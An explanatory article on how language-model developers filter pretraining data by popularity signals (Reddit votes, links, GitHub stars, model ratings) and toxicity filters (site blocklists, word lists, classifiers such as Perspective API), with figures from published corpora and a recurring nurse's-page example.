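# Popularity and Toxicity Filters for Language Model Pretraining Data

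## What are popularity filters and toxicity filters?

A language model learns to write by predicting text in a very large collection of documents. Developers gather most of these documents from the public web and discard most of what they gather. They use popularity filters and toxicity filters, among others, to decide what to keep. Popularity filters keep pages that people voted for, linked to or starred, or pages that resemble them. Toxicity filters remove toxic text, which in this field means text that is rude, hateful, threatening, profane or sexually explicit. Both run before training, so the model never learns from the text they remove.

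### How developers make a corpus

The collection is called a corpus, and the long first stage of training on it is called pretraining. Most pretraining corpora start from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. The later steps are easiest to follow when developers publish everything, as the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle, does for its Olmo models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives a count for nearly every step in making the models' corpus, Dolma 3.

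They began with 104 snapshots of Common Crawl from 2013 to the end of 2024, containing 252.6 billion documents in total. Software first extracted the readable text from each page's code, a step that can already lose content. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) explains that open-source extraction tools often corrupt or drop mathematics and code, so Reflection, the company behind the model Beam, wrote its own. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), a paper on a Turkish model, also did its own extraction, because the ready-made text that Common Crawl supplies still contains menus and boilerplate.

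The Olmo team then applied a series of rules that took little compute. A blocklist of words in web addresses removed spam and adult sites, which made up 0.9% of the pool. Rules against very short and very long documents removed 40%, and rules about symbols removed another 22%. The team then used a small program to estimate each document's language and kept the English ones. These steps left 38.7 billion documents, and removing exact and near duplicates reduced that to 9.7 billion.

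Finally, two classifiers labelled every surviving document, one with a topic out of 24 and the other with a quality score. The team dropped the lowest-scoring 40% within each topic and repeated the best documents up to seven times. The finished mix has about 3.15 billion web documents, roughly one for every eighty in the crawl. (Crawlers visit the same pages again and again, so the share of distinct text that disappeared is a good deal smaller than that ratio suggests.)

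*Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual order as quality filtering, deduplication, then toxicity filtering, whereas Reflection removed duplicates first.

Training on the corpus produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Olmo 3's post-training used example answers, then pairs of better and worse answers, then reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. For the largest Olmo 3 model, the base training stages took about 47 days and post-training took about nine.

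### Why they filter, and why it is hard to see afterwards

Cost is the plainest reason to filter, because every page of spam left in the data uses up some of the money spent on training. The Olmo team spent about $11,300 on rented computers to cut 252.6 billion documents to 38.7 billion. Training its largest model, all stages included, would cost about $2.75 million at market rates for the chips.

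Models trained on filtered text also tend to get better test scores. Developers check this by training small models that differ only in their data. In *Dolma* (2024), an account of the institute's earlier corpus, Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues trained models of 1.2 billion parameters on up to 150 billion tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one). The models trained on filtered web text did better than those trained on unfiltered web text. *TBDFiltering* (2026) compared filtered text with a random sample of the same web datasets and found a clear gain across eight common benchmarks.

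A model trained on insults and pornography may produce them, and Soldaini and colleagues give this as the usual reason for removing toxic text.

Removals at this stage are hard to detect from the finished model. If a model writes badly about some subject, the web may have had little on it, a filter may have removed what there was, or post-training may have taught the model to avoid it. These causes look much alike from outside. Telling them apart would require the corpus before and after filtering, along with the base model, and companies often withhold both. Ettinger and colleagues point out that Qwen 3 32B has no released base model, though anyone can download the finished version. Even access to the corpus would leave some questions open because, as Soldaini and colleagues concede, nobody can inspect three trillion tokens in full.

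Developers can miss what a routine filter removes. Reflection tested a standard set of rules, of the kind many developers apply early on, on the mathematics, code and science pages it had chosen for Beam. The rules would have deleted 80 to 88% of the text in each area. A developer who ran them first, on all the data at once, would probably never have noticed the loss.

### What each filter does to a page

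A popularity filter selects text to keep using a popularity signal, which is a count of approval or attention such as votes, links or stars. The best-known rule keeps pages whose links got at least three upvotes on the discussion site Reddit. A toxicity filter removes text that either contains words on a blocklist, where a single match can be enough, or gets a score above some threshold from a toxicity classifier.

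But most web pages have no vote count, so developers can use a quality classifier to score them. They choose a reference corpus of text they want to treat as good and train a small program to tell it apart from ordinary web text. The program can then score any page by how closely it resembles the reference corpus. If that corpus consists of upvoted text, the classifier applies the voters' preferences to pages that nobody voted on. The examples of good text for Olmo 3's classifier included ELI5, a set of questions and answers from a Reddit forum, along with chatbot conversations.

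In a newer version of the method, a large language model rates a sample of pages and a small classifier learns to reproduce the ratings. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) explains that running the large model over a whole crawl would take too much computing. This version is less closely tied to popularity, and it selects for roughly what the developers asked the large model to look for. The same paper shows that rewriting a page in the style of Wikipedia can raise its score enough to pass the filter.

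Quality classifiers and toxicity classifiers are the same kind of model. The toxicity filters for the first version of Dolma and the quality classifier for Olmo 3 both use fastText, but the toxicity filters were trained on comments that annotators had marked as toxic. The two kinds of classifier can also catch the same pages. If a quality classifier's reference corpus contains hardly any swearing or sex, a page with either may score low on "quality" for that reason alone. Soldaini and colleagues regard the criteria behind quality filters as ideological and note that toxicity has no single definition.

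Suppose a hospital nurse writes a clear, accurate page titled "Sex after a hip replacement", and a patient posts the link on Reddit, where 60 people upvote it. The popularity filter keeps the page because of those upvotes. A quality classifier would probably score it well too, because it reads like other explanations that people liked. But a blocklist removes it for containing the word "sex". In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) ran a widely used blocklist over samples of Common Crawl, and "sex" was among the five most common matches. If the nurse had written about wound dressings instead and nobody had shared the page, it would have passed the blocklist but failed the popularity filter. A developer who requires pages to pass both filters would lose both of these pages.

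### What developers disclose

Stranisci and Hardmeier also read 55 technical reports on English-language models and their data. They found most of the reports through public leaderboards and sorted the developers' descriptions into eight strategies. The right-hand column lists the models, with the corpus in brackets where the survey gives one.

| Strategy | What the developers do | Models in the survey |
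|---|---|---|
| Authoritative sources | Take text only from trusted collections such as Wikipedia | BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet, DeBERTa, ERNIE 3.0, LinkBERT, Vega v2 |
| Document seeding | Pick web pages by a rule, such as Reddit votes | GPT-3, DSIR, Mamba, MPT-7B, MAmmoTH2 |
| Quality-based | Drop pages that differ too much from a reference corpus | GPT-3, Gopher, GLaM, Mamba, MAmmoTH2 |
| Toxicity classifier | Drop text that a classifier scores as harmful | Qwen, Gemma, OLMo (Dolma), Yi-Lightning |
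| Rule-based | Drop text that matches a word list or similar rule | T5 (C4), Falcon, Gemma |
| URL blacklist | Drop whole websites | Falcon |
| Human-in-the-loop | Have people choose sources or label examples | LaMDA, BLOOM (ROOTS), Phi-3.5 |
| Safety policy | Apply the company's own policy | Gemini, EXAONE 3.5, INCITE (RedPajama), Llama 3 |
| No strategy mentioned | | Alpaca, Claude, GPT-4, Zephyr, DeepSeek-V3, Grok-2, Jamba, Mixtral, Nova, Reka |

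Document seeding and the quality-based strategy both use popularity. GPT-3 is listed under both and under none of the toxicity strategies. The sorting is rough, because Stranisci and Hardmeier mention elsewhere in the paper that Gopher and Gemini used Perspective API, a toxicity scoring service from Google Jigsaw, yet neither model is in the row for toxicity classifiers. Llama 3 is also an odd case because its developers detected toxic text but didn't remove it, and kept the information for a later step.

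The survey also found that developers have become less forthcoming about their filters. The makers of early models such as BERT did not consider harmful text at all. Later developers described their filters and sometimes published the results. C4, for example, is a cleaned English corpus from a 2019 Common Crawl snapshot, available both with and without its word-list filter. Recent reports tend to offer only a sentence or two. Gemma's developers, for instance, say only that they used heuristics and classifiers against harmful or low-quality content. This finding is a judgement from reading the reports, and the survey has no count by year.

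Other counts also suggest that disclosure has declined, though less dramatically. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, scored 41 model entries on 24 criteria for pretraining disclosure, then compared each release with the previous one in the same family. Scores fell in 11 of 24 comparisons, rose in six and stayed level in seven. Among the 27 entries whose developers published the model's weights but little else, 14 met the criterion for explaining the purpose of their data processing and only six met the one for describing its techniques. All 14 of the more fully open entries met both. Wan (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, reports a steeper drop, from an average of 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but that edition also added criteria and companies, so some of the fall may come from a harder test. A developer who writes nothing about filters may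 still use them, and Islam and Zaman note that a zero in their audit means only that disclosure was insufficient. They add that describing post-training does not make up for failing to describe pretraining.

The developers who do describe their filters report rather different methods. The step-by-step breakdown of Dolma 3's web pipeline includes the blocklist for web addresses but no toxicity classifier, although the first Dolma had two, one for hate and one for "not safe for work" content. Adult pages that get past the blocklist can still be classified under their own topic, and the team sets each topic's share of the corpus largely by how much it helps on benchmarks. However, the topic classifier found only 57.5% of the adult pages in a test set.

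Reflection states that it filtered harmful content and personal information out of Beam's pretraining data. Its quality classifier, which imitates the judgements of a large language model, removed 55% of the English web text left after deduplication and simpler rules. Popularity still affects part of the code data, where Reflection uses stars and forks on the code-sharing site GitHub to choose which of several identical files to keep. Reflection also tested its classifier and two widely used open ones on a small set of difficult pages, including well-written pages on taboo subjects, which are similar to the nurse's case. On the scale it used, 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. The open classifiers scored 0.52 and 0.65, and Reflection's own scored 0.91. Reflection picked the pages to expose failures, so the low scores should not be read as typical.

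*From Data to Device* (2026) describes the older tools used to filter data for ELMOD, a small German-first model for phones. These are a public blacklist of web addresses and a well-known list of "dirty words" in German and English. The developers remove a text only when its proportion of profane words exceeds a limit, so they might well keep the nurse's page. Their whole pipeline cut 4.83 trillion words to 0.94 trillion.

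### Three claims to keep apart

Arguments about these filters often combine claims that need different evidence. One claim is that a filter removes more of one group's writing, or more of the text about that group, than it does for other groups. This is a claim about the corpus, and counting what the filter removes is enough to check it, as Stranisci and Hardmeier did for seven filters.

A second claim is that the model behaves differently as a result. Supporting this claim requires training models on differently filtered text and comparing them. A count of deletions is not enough, even if it is lopsided.

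The third claim is that the filter harms people, such as a patient who gets worse advice or a writer who suffers because the model handles their dialect badly. A blocklist could delete every page like the nurse's without harming patients. The model might still answer questions about hip replacements well, because the same facts appear on pages without the blocked word. Or it might answer them badly, but patients might keep asking their nurse instead.

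## How do popularity filters choose documents?

OpenAI devised the best-known popularity filter to collect training text for GPT-2, a language model it announced in February 2019. Common Crawl had plenty of pages, but their quality was unreliable, and paying people to sort them would have been expensive. OpenAI instead used the votes that Reddit users had already cast on a huge number of links.

### Votes on Reddit

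Reddit users post links, other users vote the posts up or down, and each post gets a score, or "karma", of roughly its upvotes minus its downvotes. To build its WebText corpus, OpenAI kept only pages whose links on Reddit had received at least 3 karma, according to a footnote in its *Better language models and their implications* (2019). WebText had about 8 million pages and 40 gigabytes of text.

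*WebText Background*, in the documentation for the later imitation OpenWebText2, describes how OpenAI built WebText. OpenAI gathered the links from every Reddit submission up to December 2017 that met the threshold and removed repeated addresses. It dropped Wikipedia, which it already had as a separate dataset, then removed duplicate text and non-English pages using undisclosed cleaning rules.

OpenAI never published the whole of WebText, so Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen built an open copy, OpenWebText, using the same threshold. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Open Web Text Corpus* (2021), they downloaded the linked pages and removed non-English text, near duplicates, and anything shorter than 128 tokens, which left 38 gigabytes. The copy is close to WebText in size, but Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues found in *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) that the two corpora overlap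 by only about 29%. They cover different but overlapping periods of Reddit.

### What a vote measures

OpenAI took karma as a rough sign that other users found a link interesting, "whether educational or funny". The 3-karma minimum can hardly support a stronger claim, because Reddit counts the poster's own vote by default, so upvotes from two other users are enough if nobody downvotes the link. The rule also treats a page with 3 karma the same as a page with 30,000.

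People vote on a post, which is usually a headline and a link, and they can do so without opening the page. An accurate explanation of the tides could get 3 karma, and so could a joke or a false story that pleased the people who saw it. Approval also depends on where the link appears. In a subreddit for chemists it means that some chemists liked the link, and in a subreddit for conspiracy theorists it means that some conspiracy theorists did. Low karma says even less about a page, because most pages never appear on Reddit at all. (Reddit's users also skew male, so the votes come from a particular slice of the public.)

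Gehman and colleagues measured how much toxic text remains in corpora filtered by Reddit votes. They scored WebText and OpenWebText with Perspective API and counted a document as toxic if its score, an estimated probability of toxicity, was at least 0.5. About 4.3% of WebText was toxic, or roughly 340,000 documents, compared with 2.1% of OpenWebText. WebText had twice the rate of its copy even though OpenAI had excluded links from a list of sexually explicit and offensive subreddits. Gehman and colleagues don't explain the difference.

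RealToxicityPrompts also traced where the pages came from. WebText has no record of its web addresses, so the paper used OpenWebText and the documents, at least 2.3 million, that appear in both corpora. At least 212,000 OpenWebText documents, about 3%, had been shared on subreddits that Reddit later banned or "quarantined" (restricted access to). These documents were substantially more toxic than the rest. GPT-2's training data included at least 40,000 documents shared on the quarantined r/The_Donald and 4,000 from the banned r/WhiteRights. These figures are minimums because the records of who posted what are incomplete.

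Similarly, Gehman and colleagues found that news sites with lower outside ratings for factual reliability tended to have a higher proportion of toxic documents (a rank correlation of −0.35, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). At least 272,000 of the documents in both corpora came from news sites with low or mixed reliability.

The subreddit figures count links by where people posted them, and people post plenty of ordinary news stories in unpleasant forums. The 4.3% figure includes some false positives, because Perspective is known to overrate the toxicity of text that mentions minorities or uses African American English. In a check of 100 OpenWebText documents, the researchers' own judgements agreed with Perspective's 88% of the time. Gehman and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that 0.1 to 3% of online content is abusive, and suggest that the two corpora simply reflect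 the natural rate. They didn't score unfiltered Common Crawl for comparison, so their study is good evidence that voters let toxic pages through but no evidence that they favour them.

### Links between websites

Even developers who never use Reddit votes get data shaped by popularity, because Common Crawl chooses what to download partly by counting links. In *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, a study for Mozilla, Baack (2024) interviewed Common Crawl's director and its main crawl engineer. In August 2023 Common Crawl's database held about 25 billion web addresses, but each crawl fetched only three to five billion pages.

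To choose among them, Common Crawl ranks web domains by harmonic centrality. For every other domain, it counts the fewest links a reader would have to follow to get from there to the domain in question. It divides 1 by that number and adds up the results:

H(x) = Σ 1 / d(y, x)

Here d(y, x) is the number of links on the shortest path from domain y to domain x. If 20 domains link directly to a hospital's website and another 300 are two links away, they add 20 × 1 + 300 × ½ = 170 to its score. Direct links from 50,000 domains would add 50,000 to a national newspaper's score. Harmonic centrality treats all sites alike, unlike Google's better-known PageRank, which gives extra weight to links from important sites. Common Crawl chose harmonic centrality because it seemed better at avoiding spam.

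The crawler combines this score with a bonus or penalty that depends on when it last fetched an address, then works down the ranking until it reaches the limit for that crawl. A domain's score also determines how many of its pages the crawler takes. A site like Wikipedia therefore appears in every crawl, while sites with lower scores appear in some crawls but not others. Common Crawl had already fetched about half of the addresses in each crawl.

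Links are a poor guide to which pages developers will want. In *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, a Common Crawl Foundation study, Ostendorff (2026) compared centrality with ten of the classifiers that developers use to select pages. In a simulation limited to 10% of the pages, crawling the most central sites first collected 0.7 to 1.8 times as many high-scoring pages as crawling sites at random. Crawling with advance knowledge of each site's quality would have collected four to eight times as many.

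In the real crawl, too, how fully Common Crawl had covered a site was almost unrelated to the share of its pages that passed a strict quality filter (the correlation was −0.08 across 5.65 million sites). The least-covered sites had the largest share of passing pages, about 20%, against 4% for sites that Common Crawl had fetched almost completely. Ostendorff estimates that one crawl in early 2024 missed 58 million high-scoring pages whose addresses Common Crawl already had, many of them on news sites and in scholarly archives. The estimate assumes that a site's unfetched pages are as good as its fetched ones.

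"Quality" in this study means only a high score from a classifier, and the classifiers disagree with each other, especially about pages that aren't in English. Common Crawl aims for a broad sample of the web that many kinds of researchers can use, and it never set out to collect training data for language models. But a developer who applies a quality classifier to Common Crawl still combines two largely unrelated selections, so a well-written page on an obscure site can be left out before the classifier scores it.

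### Stars on GitHub

For computer code, the usual popularity signal is the star, which GitHub users give to projects they like or want to find again. Xu, Alon and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models of Code*, used stars to build the corpus for the PolyCoder model. They copied the most popular projects with at least 50 stars in each of 12 programming languages. They stopped at about 25,000 projects per language so that the most popular languages wouldn't dominate. This produced 147,095 projects and 631 gigabytes of code. Removing duplicates and very long or very short files reduced it to 254 gigabytes. Xu and colleagues note that the Pile, a large mixed corpus from the research group EleutherAI, had taken its code from projects with more than 100 stars.

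People star whole projects, so a filter based on stars keeps every file in a popular project, including the bad ones. People also star projects for reasons unrelated to the code. *Adoption and Evolution of Code Style and Best Programming Practices* (2026), a study of programming habits, relies on the common assumption that popular projects have better code. It gathered 1,036 Java projects with at least 1,814 stars each. The smallest contained 29 lines of code, so people probably starred it for something other than its engineering.

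### Scoring pages that nobody voted on

WebText's 8 million pages were enough for GPT-2, but GPT-3 was more than a hundred times larger, and OpenAI needed far more text than Reddit's links could supply. It went back to Common Crawl and trained a classifier to find pages that resembled those OpenAI already trusted.

An appendix to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper, describes a classifier that scored web pages by how closely their vocabulary resembled that of trusted collections. It was trained on WebText, Wikipedia and a collection of books as examples of good text, and on unfiltered Common Crawl pages as examples of ordinary text. The classifier was a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that adds up the evidence from individual features and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. The features were word counts for each page, so the classifier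 ignored word order and whether statements were true.

Most filters would then keep every page above a fixed score. OpenAI used a lottery instead. For each page, a program drew a random number from a Pareto distribution, which mostly produces small numbers and occasionally a large one, and kept the page if

random draw > 1 − score

A setting called α controls how quickly large draws become rare, and OpenAI set it to 9. In the version of the distribution that OpenAI's software uses, the chance of drawing a number larger than x is (1 + x)^−α. Replacing x with 1 − score gives the chance of keeping a page:

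P(keep) = (2 − score)^−9

A page with a score of 0.9 has a chance of 1.1^−9, or about 42%. The table also shows the chances for α = 3, the value EleutherAI chose when it reused the rule for the Pile.

| Classifier score | Chance of keeping the page, α = 9 (GPT-3) | Chance of keeping the page, α = 3 (the Pile) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 42% | 75% |
| 0.7 | 9.4% | 46% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 30% |
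| 0.1 | 0.3% | 15% |
| 0 | 0.2% | 12.5% |

Under the GPT-3 rule, a page needs a score of about 0.92 to have an even chance of being kept. A nurse's unshared page on wound dressings might score 0.7 for its plain explanatory prose, and the filter would still discard it nine times out of ten.

Every page still has some chance of being kept, because OpenAI wanted mostly high-scoring pages along with a few that looked unlike the trusted text. Those few can add up when a crawl contains many low-scoring pages. *AboutMe* (2024), a study of filters for English pretraining data, found that classifiers of this type give most Common Crawl pages low scores. If a crawl had 1,000 pages scoring 0.9 and 100,000 scoring 0.1, the rule would keep about 420 of the first group and 310 of the second.

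OpenAI chose 9 so that the scores of the surviving pages would match those its classifier gave to WebText. The pages that Reddit's users had approved therefore determined how strict the filter was. Filtering and deduplication together cut 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes.

Reddit votes also influenced GPT-3 directly. An expanded version of WebText was a small part of the collection but supplied 22% of the text used in training, and the model went through it 2.9 times on average. Training covered less than half of the filtered Common Crawl text. OpenAI also removed WebText pages from the Common Crawl portion, leaving largely text that resembled popular pages but was not in WebText.

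EleutherAI relied on Reddit even more heavily for the Common Crawl part of its corpus. According to *The Pile* (2021), its classifier's only examples of good text came from OpenWebText2, a larger collection of Reddit links running to April 2020. With α at 3 the filter kept 24% of pages, and with α at 9 it would have kept 6%. EleutherAI picked 3 because that left the amount of text it needed. Other developers inherited this choice when they used the Pile's version of Common Crawl, which Baack's review of 47 text-generating models from 2019 to 2023 lists among the most used filtered versions.

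Meta relied on the judgment of Wikipedia editors to filter web pages for LLaMA, its 2023 model. The company trained a classifier to distinguish pages that Wikipedia cites as references from randomly chosen pages, then discarded pages that didn't resemble references. A citation is a stricter test than an upvote, because an editor has to believe that the page supports a particular statement.

### Ratings by language models

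The developers of FineWeb-Edu, a public corpus of educational web pages, used a language model instead of voters and editors to choose documents. They started with FineWeb, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens that they had already cleaned with simpler rules, and looked for the educational pages in it. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes the procedure in detail.

The developers gave 460,000 random pages to Llama 3 70B, a large model from Meta, and asked it to award each page up to five points. A page earns one point for containing some basic information on an educational topic, even among advertisements. It earns a third for being coherent and introducing ideas relevant to school curricula, a fourth for resembling a textbook chapter, and a fifth for being outstanding material for teaching young children. The developers aimed the instructions at school level because they didn't want the model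 to favour highly technical pages such as scientific abstracts.

To extend the ratings to all of FineWeb, the developers used a small existing model that turns text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and trained a simple formula to predict Llama's score from those numbers. They trained it on 410,000 of the ratings and kept 50,000 for testing. The resulting classifier matched Llama's scores fairly well. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed pages and wrongly accepted ones, was 82% for identifying pages with at least three points. Scoring the full corpus took 6,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips. The developers kept pages that scored three or more, which left 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9% of the original.

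This process doesn't use votes, but the classifier still selects strongly by subject. Compared with FineWeb, the filtered corpus has more text about education, history and politics, and less about business, entertainment and travel. The filter would probably reject the nurse's page about sex after a hip replacement despite its 60 upvotes, because primary schools don't teach that subject, however clear and accurate the page is.

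Llama's ratings may also be inaccurate. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* reports an experiment in which master's students rated 100 pages using the same instructions. Their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than those of a later version of Llama, a large gap on a five-point scale with a threshold of three. The pages weren't typical, because the researchers had picked those whose scores changed most when a model rewrote them in the style of Wikipedia. Still, the result suggests that some of the classifier's errors come from the ratings it was trained on. In the main experiment, which used 100,000 random pages and three different classifiers, the same kind of rewriting lifted roughly 5 to 7% of pages over the threshold.

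Llama 3, the rating model, was itself trained on data filtered with a classifier for educational content, so its ratings of pages may partly reflect that earlier filter.

### Which signals recent corpora use

Link centrality has the widest reach of any direct signal in 2026 because so many developers start from Common Crawl. They may not think of it as a filter, since Common Crawl applies it before they download anything.

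Classifiers have largely replaced the Reddit threshold. Hugging Face's *OpenWebText2* page now lists that dataset as defunct because the source data is no longer available. Reddit still influences filtering through the reference corpora used to train classifiers. *DataComp-LM* (2024) trained its classifier, which keeps the top 10% of pages, on Reddit's ELI5 forum and a set of chatbot conversations, and Olmo 3's classifier used similar material. Ostendorff describes small, fast classifiers trained on reference corpora as the prevailing choice for English.

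Developers still use stars to select code, but with lower thresholds or in smaller roles. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) required 10 stars for the projects its developers collected from GitHub themselves, as a first check before other filters. Reflection uses stars only to choose between identical files. *Seed-Coder* (2025) uses model ratings instead of a star threshold as its main test of quality. A language model rated code files from 0 to 10, a smaller model learned to predict the ratings, and the developers dropped about the lowest-scoring 10%. The ratings can separate a good file from a bad one in the same project, which stars can't do.

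For web text, several recent projects have copied FineWeb-Edu's method but changed the rating model. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), from a Japanese team, repeated the whole procedure with Alibaba's openly available Qwen3-32B because the team objected to the restrictions attached to Llama 3. It scored all 24.5 billion documents in FineWeb. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), which describes a Portuguese corpus, used an earlier Qwen model to rate 700,000 documents for educational quality and toxicity, then trained small classifiers on each set of ratings. Its quality and toxicity filters are therefore both based on the judgements of a single language model.

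## How do toxicity filters decide what to remove?

The toxicity filters that need the least compute compare a page's web address with a list of unwanted sites. They don't use the page's text, so developers can run them before extracting it.

### Lists of websites

Many developers use UT1, a collection of site lists that schools use to restrict internet access. Each list covers a theme, such as adult content or gambling. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022), a paper on the OSCAR corpus, explains that both people and software add entries, and that the maintainer, Fabrice Prigent, updates the lists two or three times a week. The adult list has about 3.7 million entries, including some social networks, where users may post adult material alongside other content.

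*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes the filter used for RefinedWeb, the web corpus behind the Falcon models. The filter used a combined blocklist of 4.6 million domains. It also scored the words in each web address, giving more weight to the worst ones, so it could remove sites that were not on the list.

Blocking whole sites removes harmless pages along with harmful ones. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a strict version of this approach. The developers blocked a site if the UT1 blocklist included it, or if the share of its pages containing a banned expression was above 0.005, which seems to mean one page in 200. Under that rule, a medical site with 1,000 articles would be blocked if six of them contained a banned expression. The developers set the limit by hand and accepted blocking many harmless sites because they cared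 more about catching the harmful ones.

### The C4 word list

When Google's researchers built C4, they removed any page containing a word on a public list of "bad words", wherever the word appeared and whatever it meant there (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019, *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*). Some of their other rules were just as blunt. For example, they removed every page with a curly bracket, because curly brackets are common in computer code and rare in prose.

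The photo agency Shutterstock created its *List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* (2012) to keep embarrassing words out of its search suggestions and recommendations, not to filter training data. To choose the words, the company asked, "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?", and it admits that the answers are subjective. A search box loses almost nothing by never suggesting "sex", but filtering a corpus with the list removes the whole page where the word appears. Sightengine, a company that sells moderation software, counts 403 English entries, mostly about sex and almost none about hate speech. An openly racist page can therefore pass if its writer avoids slurs and swearing.

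Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, measured how much the list removed. C4 has 395 million documents and 198 billion tokens without the word-list filter, and 365 million documents and 156 billion tokens with it. The list therefore removed about 8% of the documents but 21% of the tokens. By these figures, the removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens, more than three times the average for those that stayed.

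Long pages are more exposed because every extra word is another chance of a match. Suppose one word in 10,000 on ordinary pages is on the list, and the matches fall at random. The chance of removing a page of n words is then

P(remove) = 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^n

which is 4% for a page of 400 words and 39% for a page of 5,000. (Some kinds of page that deserve removal may also be long, so this effect needn't explain the whole gap.)

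Dodge and colleagues also sorted 100,000 of the removed documents into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, containing 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law and politics. Most of the remaining 69% were probably not what the list was meant to remove, though some may have been harmful, since a page about politics can be hateful.

Developers can also use the same list less strictly, removing a text only when listed words exceed a set share of its words. *From Data to Device* sets this limit at 0.5% for its German corpus. The rule would still remove a 1,000-word version of the nurse's page about sex after a hip replacement if the page used the word "sex" more than five times.

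Other filters combine word lists with classifiers. Soldaini and colleagues report that OpenAI did this for GPT-4, removing erotic text and other material that broke its usage policies. But Stranisci and Hardmeier's survey lists GPT-4 among the models with no stated filtering strategy.

### Where the labels come from

A toxicity classifier learns from examples that people have labelled, and many of the early examples were arguments between Wikipedia editors. *Wikipedia Talk Labels* contains more than 100,000 comments from English Wikipedia's discussion pages. Several paid crowd workers marked each comment as toxic or healthy. Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective API, also released talk-page comments for public competitions, with extra labels for severe toxicity, obscenity, threats, insults and identity attacks.

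A larger set came from Civil Comments, a commenting platform that closed in 2017 and left about two million public comments. Each comment's label is the fraction of raters who found it toxic, according to Sketch Engine's *Toxicity Corpus*. In an example from VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*, if seven out of ten raters call a comment toxic, a system trained on these labels might predict a 70% chance that a reader will find it toxic.

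Jigsaw publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to drive people out of a discussion. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, point out that the instructions for annotators required only rudeness or the expected effect on readers, not both. They also cite evidence that toxic posts often keep people reading and replying.

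These labels are better suited to moderating comments, where the main problem is people being nasty to each other, than to filtering a web crawl. A polite essay in favour of ethnic cleansing isn't rude in the usual sense, and a historian's account of a massacre may be full of words that appear mostly in threats.

### Removing single sentences

Soldaini and colleagues trained Dolma's two fastText filters on the competition comments. FastText represents words and short phrases as lists of numbers, averages them, and turns the average into a score between 0 and 1. It is fast enough to score billions of sentences, but it captures little word order beyond short phrases.

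The filters' names are slightly misleading. For the "hate" filter, the team counted every comment with a toxic label as hate unless its only label was "obscene", so the examples included ordinary insults as well as attacks on groups. For the "not safe for work" filter, the team used the comments labelled obscene. Soldaini and colleagues stress that this filter catches toxic remarks on sexual or obscene topics, not sexual content in general. It would probably leave in most of the nurse's page, along with some calmly written pornography.

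The team tested two thresholds. At 0.4, the filters removed 5.5 to 7.3% of the text, and at 0.0004 they removed 29.1 to 34.9%. Most scores are close to either 0 or 1, so any threshold between 0.1 and 0.9 would have removed a similar amount. Most of the additional text removed at 0.0004 came from sentences that the classifier scored as almost certainly harmless. Small models trained on the more heavily filtered text generally did better on benchmarks, but the team chose 0.4 because it needed the text. Its other filters had removed largely different material, so the total loss was larger than expected.

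Dolma's filters delete only the sentences that score above the threshold, whereas the C4 rule deletes whole pages. If a news article quoted a minister's insult and then explained why she resigned over it, a page-level filter would delete the whole article. A sentence-level filter would delete only the quotation, so the model would be trained on the explanation without the insult itself.

Page-level removal works better than sentence-level removal on a forum thread that is abusive from start to finish. A sentence-level filter would leave the replies that happened to score low for toxicity, some of which would make no sense alone. It is also poor at distinguishing a quoted insult from a direct one, because the words that identify the speaker are often in the previous sentence.

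### Perspective API

Perspective API gives a passage a toxicity score between 0 and 1, with separate scores for severe toxicity, insults, threats, profanity and identity attacks. Jigsaw launched it in 2017 for comment sections and never charged for it. Lucy Vasserman of Jigsaw said in Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023) that companies including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had used it to test their models' output and reduce harmful training data. Hartmann and colleagues found 29 papers that used it to filter pretraining data.

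A Perspective score reflects the classifier's confidence that a text is toxic. Text that scores 0.8 isn't twice as toxic as text that scores 0.4, and 80% of readers wouldn't necessarily object to it. Jigsaw scaled the scores against a collection in which half the text was toxic, so they reflect confidence for text that is toxic far more often than web text is. Developers still have to choose a threshold for removing text, and many don't report it. Google used Perspective on the training data for its PaLM 2 model, but Soldaini and colleagues note that it didn't publish the threshold or say whether it scored sentences or whole pages.

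Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective scores only the first 501 characters of a text, roughly 80 words, and that Jigsaw doesn't document this limit. A developer who submits a 6,000-character page gets a score for only the first twelfth of it.

Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, avoided the limit by splitting each page into 500-character pieces, scoring each piece with Perspective, and using the highest score. They tested this on 491 web pages that two experts had labelled. With a threshold of 0.4, Perspective flagged 51% of the toxic pages, and 80% of the pages it flagged were toxic.

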